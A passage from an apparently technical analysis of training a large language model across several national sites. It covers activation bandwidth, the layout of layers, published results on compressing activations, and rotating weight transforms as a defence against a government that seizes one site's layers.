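K is the number of stages, width is the length of the vectors, bytes is the storage for each number, ρ is the share of the data left after compression, and B is the network's speed in bytes per second. The factor of 2 accounts for both directions.

A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up about 16 KB, and one crosses each boundary in each direction for every token. A run on 10 trillion tokens would therefore send 164 petabytes each way across every boundary, which over 90 days is 21 GB, or about 170 gigabits, per second. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) gives a speed of about 300 gigabits per second for the links that carry this traffic inside a data centre.

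Linking three boundaries at that rate would take serious engineering, but dedicated long-distance fibre can carry the load. The load is still far more than the 2 to 5 gigabits per second that Google used to train a much smaller model across four regions with data parallelism. A frontier model with longer vectors would need proportionally more bandwidth.

### Scattered layers

If the four sites took turns holding layers, site A would hold layers 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 77. K in the formula would then count separate runs of layers instead of sites, and the vectors would cross a border 79 times. Longer runs would mean fewer crossings. The table assumes that one lap of the sites is 20,000 km of fibre.

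| Layout of the 80 layers | Crossings | Traffic each way, all crossings, uncompressed | Light delay per generated token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| four sites, 20 consecutive layers each | 3 | 63 GB/s | 0.1 seconds |
| eight sites, 10 consecutive layers each | 7 | 147 GB/s | 0.1 seconds |
| four sites, taking turns every five layers | 15 | 316 GB/s | 0.4 seconds |
| four sites, taking turns every layer | 79 | 1,660 GB/s | 2 seconds |

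Compression can reduce the traffic but not the delay. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) measured about 6.5 milliseconds per hop between small computers on a local network, though transmitting the 16 KB took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Halving the data did not make the hops faster. One remedy is speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little compute and the full model checks them in one pass, so that one trip covers several tokens. Even if that cut the two-second delay to half a second per token, the model would still be painfully slow to use.

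No published experiment compares scattered layers with consecutive ones. A stage of scattered layers would contain no neighbouring layers, and Tamkin and colleagues' shuffled BERT suggests that much of the value of trained layers comes from how they work in sequence. But the scattered layers would keep their original order and places in the stack, and almost every missing layer would be within two places of a trained one. BERT recovered easily from a reset layer when both its neighbours were intact. Xu and colleagues likewise found that trained weights helped most when a little of every layer was kept.

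Scattering would also give every site a few early layers, and all of a site's layers would read and write the same residual stream. A state could try running its 20 layers as a heavily pruned model, which it can't sensibly do with a block from the middle. Scattering could therefore lower r, leaving the project with 26 times the traffic and a weaker safeguard.

### How far compression can go

Rounding each number from two bytes to one only halves the traffic. Larger savings rely on a regularity in the vectors. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, studied a small model with vectors of 1,024 numbers. They subtracted each token's own embedding and found that about 250 directions accounted for at least 99% of the remainder, measured by the sum of its squares. A stage can therefore send only the coordinates along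 a few directions:

z = (x − e)A

x̂ = zAᵀ + e′

Here x is the full vector, e is the token's entry in a table at the sending stage, and A is a matrix whose few columns are the chosen directions. The receiving stage reconstructs the vector as x̂, adding the entry e′ from its own table. The sender also sends the token's number in the vocabulary, which takes hardly any bandwidth, so the receiver can look up e′.

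Janson and colleagues let each boundary learn its own directions, while *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) requires all layers to make their changes within one small shared set of directions. Aboudib and colleagues add a small trained network at each boundary that compresses 4,096 numbers into as few as 32 and expands them again on the other side.

| Test | Model size | Reduction in traffic | Effect on the model |
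| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramasinghe and colleagues, own method | up to 8 billion | up to 100-fold | no loss reported |
| Janson and colleagues, testing the same method | 1 billion | 8-fold | loss 14–15% higher |
| Janson and colleagues, own method | 1 billion | 8-fold | loss 1.4–2.0% higher |
| Janson and colleagues, own method plus coarser rounding | 1 billion | 16-fold | loss 2.3–3.0% higher |
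| Aboudib and colleagues, own method | 2 billion | 128-fold | perplexity 21.77, against 21.75 uncompressed |

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, probably explains part of the disagreement. Aboudib and colleagues trained their compressed models with Muon and the uncompressed one with AdamW. In their tests, Muon also trained faster than AdamW without compression, so the tie between the compressed and uncompressed models hides some loss in performance from compression. They found that Muon spreads the signal over more directions, which makes the signal harder to compress. Janson and colleagues used Muon on both sides of their main comparison. They are also university researchers, whereas the two other groups work for companies that need the compression to succeed.

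In their 16-fold result, the loss rose by at most 3%, but the model's scores on four multiple-choice tests fell to about the level of guessing. It is hard to see how both can be right, and the testing may have been faulty.

The largest real run, Pluralis-8B, is more encouraging. Avraham and colleagues cut its traffic about a hundredfold and processed 170,000 tokens per second. The run assumed here would need about 1.3 million tokens per second, but with the same compression each of its boundaries would carry only 1.7 gigabits per second.

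But a 2% increase in loss can take a lot of training to make up. In Janson and colleagues' largest model it comes to about 0.05, while the second 250 billion tokens of training lowered the loss of Xu and colleagues' from-scratch model by only 0.02. A government project with three boundaries would probably do better to buy the fibre than to compress the traffic. If the layers were scattered one by one, each link between sites would carry about 420 GB per second each way, and compression would be hard to avoid. Errors made at one boundary feed into the next. The loss didn't grow much between three and seven boundaries, but scattering the layers would create 79, and none of the tests in the table that state their number of boundaries had more than seven.

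Compression also gives each host a link between words and vectors, which an ordinary middle stage lacks. Ramasinghe and colleagues store a fixed embedding table on every machine, and Janson and colleagues give each stage a small table of its own. A state that seized site B or C would get this link, but it is worth little without the missing layers. The token numbers may matter more, because they would let every host read the training text, including any private material that the partners had paid experts to write. Without compression, only the sites at the two ends need the text.

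### Changing transforms

The scrambling that Long and colleagues tried to undo comes from their defence against a volunteer who leaves a training run and rejoins under new names until he has held every stage. Suppose that one stage ends by multiplying its vectors by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying them by a matrix U. At regular intervals, the software changes both:

1. The lower stage generates a random matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹. Multiplying by one and then the other changes nothing, so VU = V T T⁻¹ U.
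2. It sends the pair to the upper stage. The lower stage replaces V with VT, and the upper stage replaces U with T⁻¹U.
3. Both stages delete T and T⁻¹.

The operator can multiply the vectors passed between two stages by an invertible matrix T and adjust the next stage's weights to undo it, which leaves the model's answers the same. If the vectors had only two numbers, T could be a quarter turn. The first stage would then send (−1, 3) instead of (3, 1), and the next stage's weights would turn it back. A thief who had the lower stage from before the change and the upper stage from after it would have two pieces that don't fit together. After many changes, he would need the product of all the matrices in between, which has 67 million entries at a width of 8,192.

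The residual stream complicates this because the vector that each layer adds to has to change form too. Long and colleagues handle this by adding matrices to each layer. These absorb the transforms from both ends of the stage, so a stage fits only if both its neighbours come from about the same time.

The transforms are random rotations, which never stretch a vector and so keep rounding errors small. After 10,000 rotations at 32-bit precision, the perplexity of two small models changed by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, the errors eventually ruined the models unless a high-precision master copy was kept on disk.

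Long and colleagues report that transforming a billion-parameter model every 30 seconds while it answers questions adds about 3% to delay, 0.1% to traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. In training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to memory use. Small GPT-2 models trained this way on 1.9 billion tokens ended with a loss within 0.01 of the ordinary models'. However, the scheme restricts the choice of optimiser. AdamW keeps running averages of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to convert those averages, so the researchers used Muon.

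These tests all ran on single machines. Generating the random matrix takes most of a transform's time, and the arithmetic grows with the cube of the width. A width of 8,192 would take about 64 times as much arithmetic as the tested width of 2,048, though a project could prepare the matrices in advance or change them less often.

The security argument assumes that most participants are honest and that the attacker has only a small share p of the machines. If the project runs R copies of each of K stages, the chance of collecting a matching set over n transforms is roughly

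(n − 2)(3pR)ᴷ

With ten stages and three copies of each, an attacker with 1% of the machines would have about a 1 in 29,000 chance of succeeding over a million transforms (nearly a year at one every 30 seconds). Without transforms, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. The formula is a good approximation only if 3pR is small, and Long and colleagues suggest keeping 3pR below about 0.2. With four national sites and one copy of each stage, p is a quarter and 3pR is 0.75, well above that. The formula also assumes that the software assigns stages at random, whereas a government always hosts the same one.

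### One seizure followed by training

The transforms offer little protection against the seizure considered here. Long and colleagues remove the redundant transforms inside a stage, so a seized block's 20 layers still fit together perfectly. Only the form of the vectors at the block's edges has changed, and the state was going to train new layers there anyway. If a new layer below the block would have learned V, it can learn VT instead. On average this should take the same number of tokens, because the layer's random starting weights favour no direction and Muon treats all rotations alike. A connecting map from an open-weight model would absorb the rotation in the same way. Scrambled stages took at least 60% of the tokens needed from scratch, but that finding applies to a thief with all the layers and doesn't show that transforms make a single block less useful.

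Transforms that also stretch the vectors might make the new layers harder to train, but they would also hurt the project's own training. Moderate stretching raised the final loss of the smallest GPT-2 model from 3.28 to 3.66, and stronger stretching eventually made training fail. The state would also have to correct only one or two distorted boundaries, compared with 15 in the scrambled Llama.

Regular transforms would be useful if a government took one stage in spring and obtained another in autumn, perhaps from a spy or an old backup. Without them, the second stage might still fit the first if the government had kept the first frozen. The surviving sites could get some of this protection with less work by applying a single transform right after the first seizure, but they would also have to destroy older backups, which would still fit the stolen stage. Regular transforms make backups from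 other dates useless, so no one has to find and delete them.

Two governments that seized their sites at the same moment would still get matching stages. Even if they seized them on different dates, neighbouring hosts could defeat the scheme by saving the matrices their machines were supposed to delete. The host of site C takes part in every transform at its boundary with site B, so it could use its records to convert an older copy of B. A volunteer network makes this difficult by assigning stages at random and making newcomers wait, but neither rule helps against a government that permanently hosts the same site.
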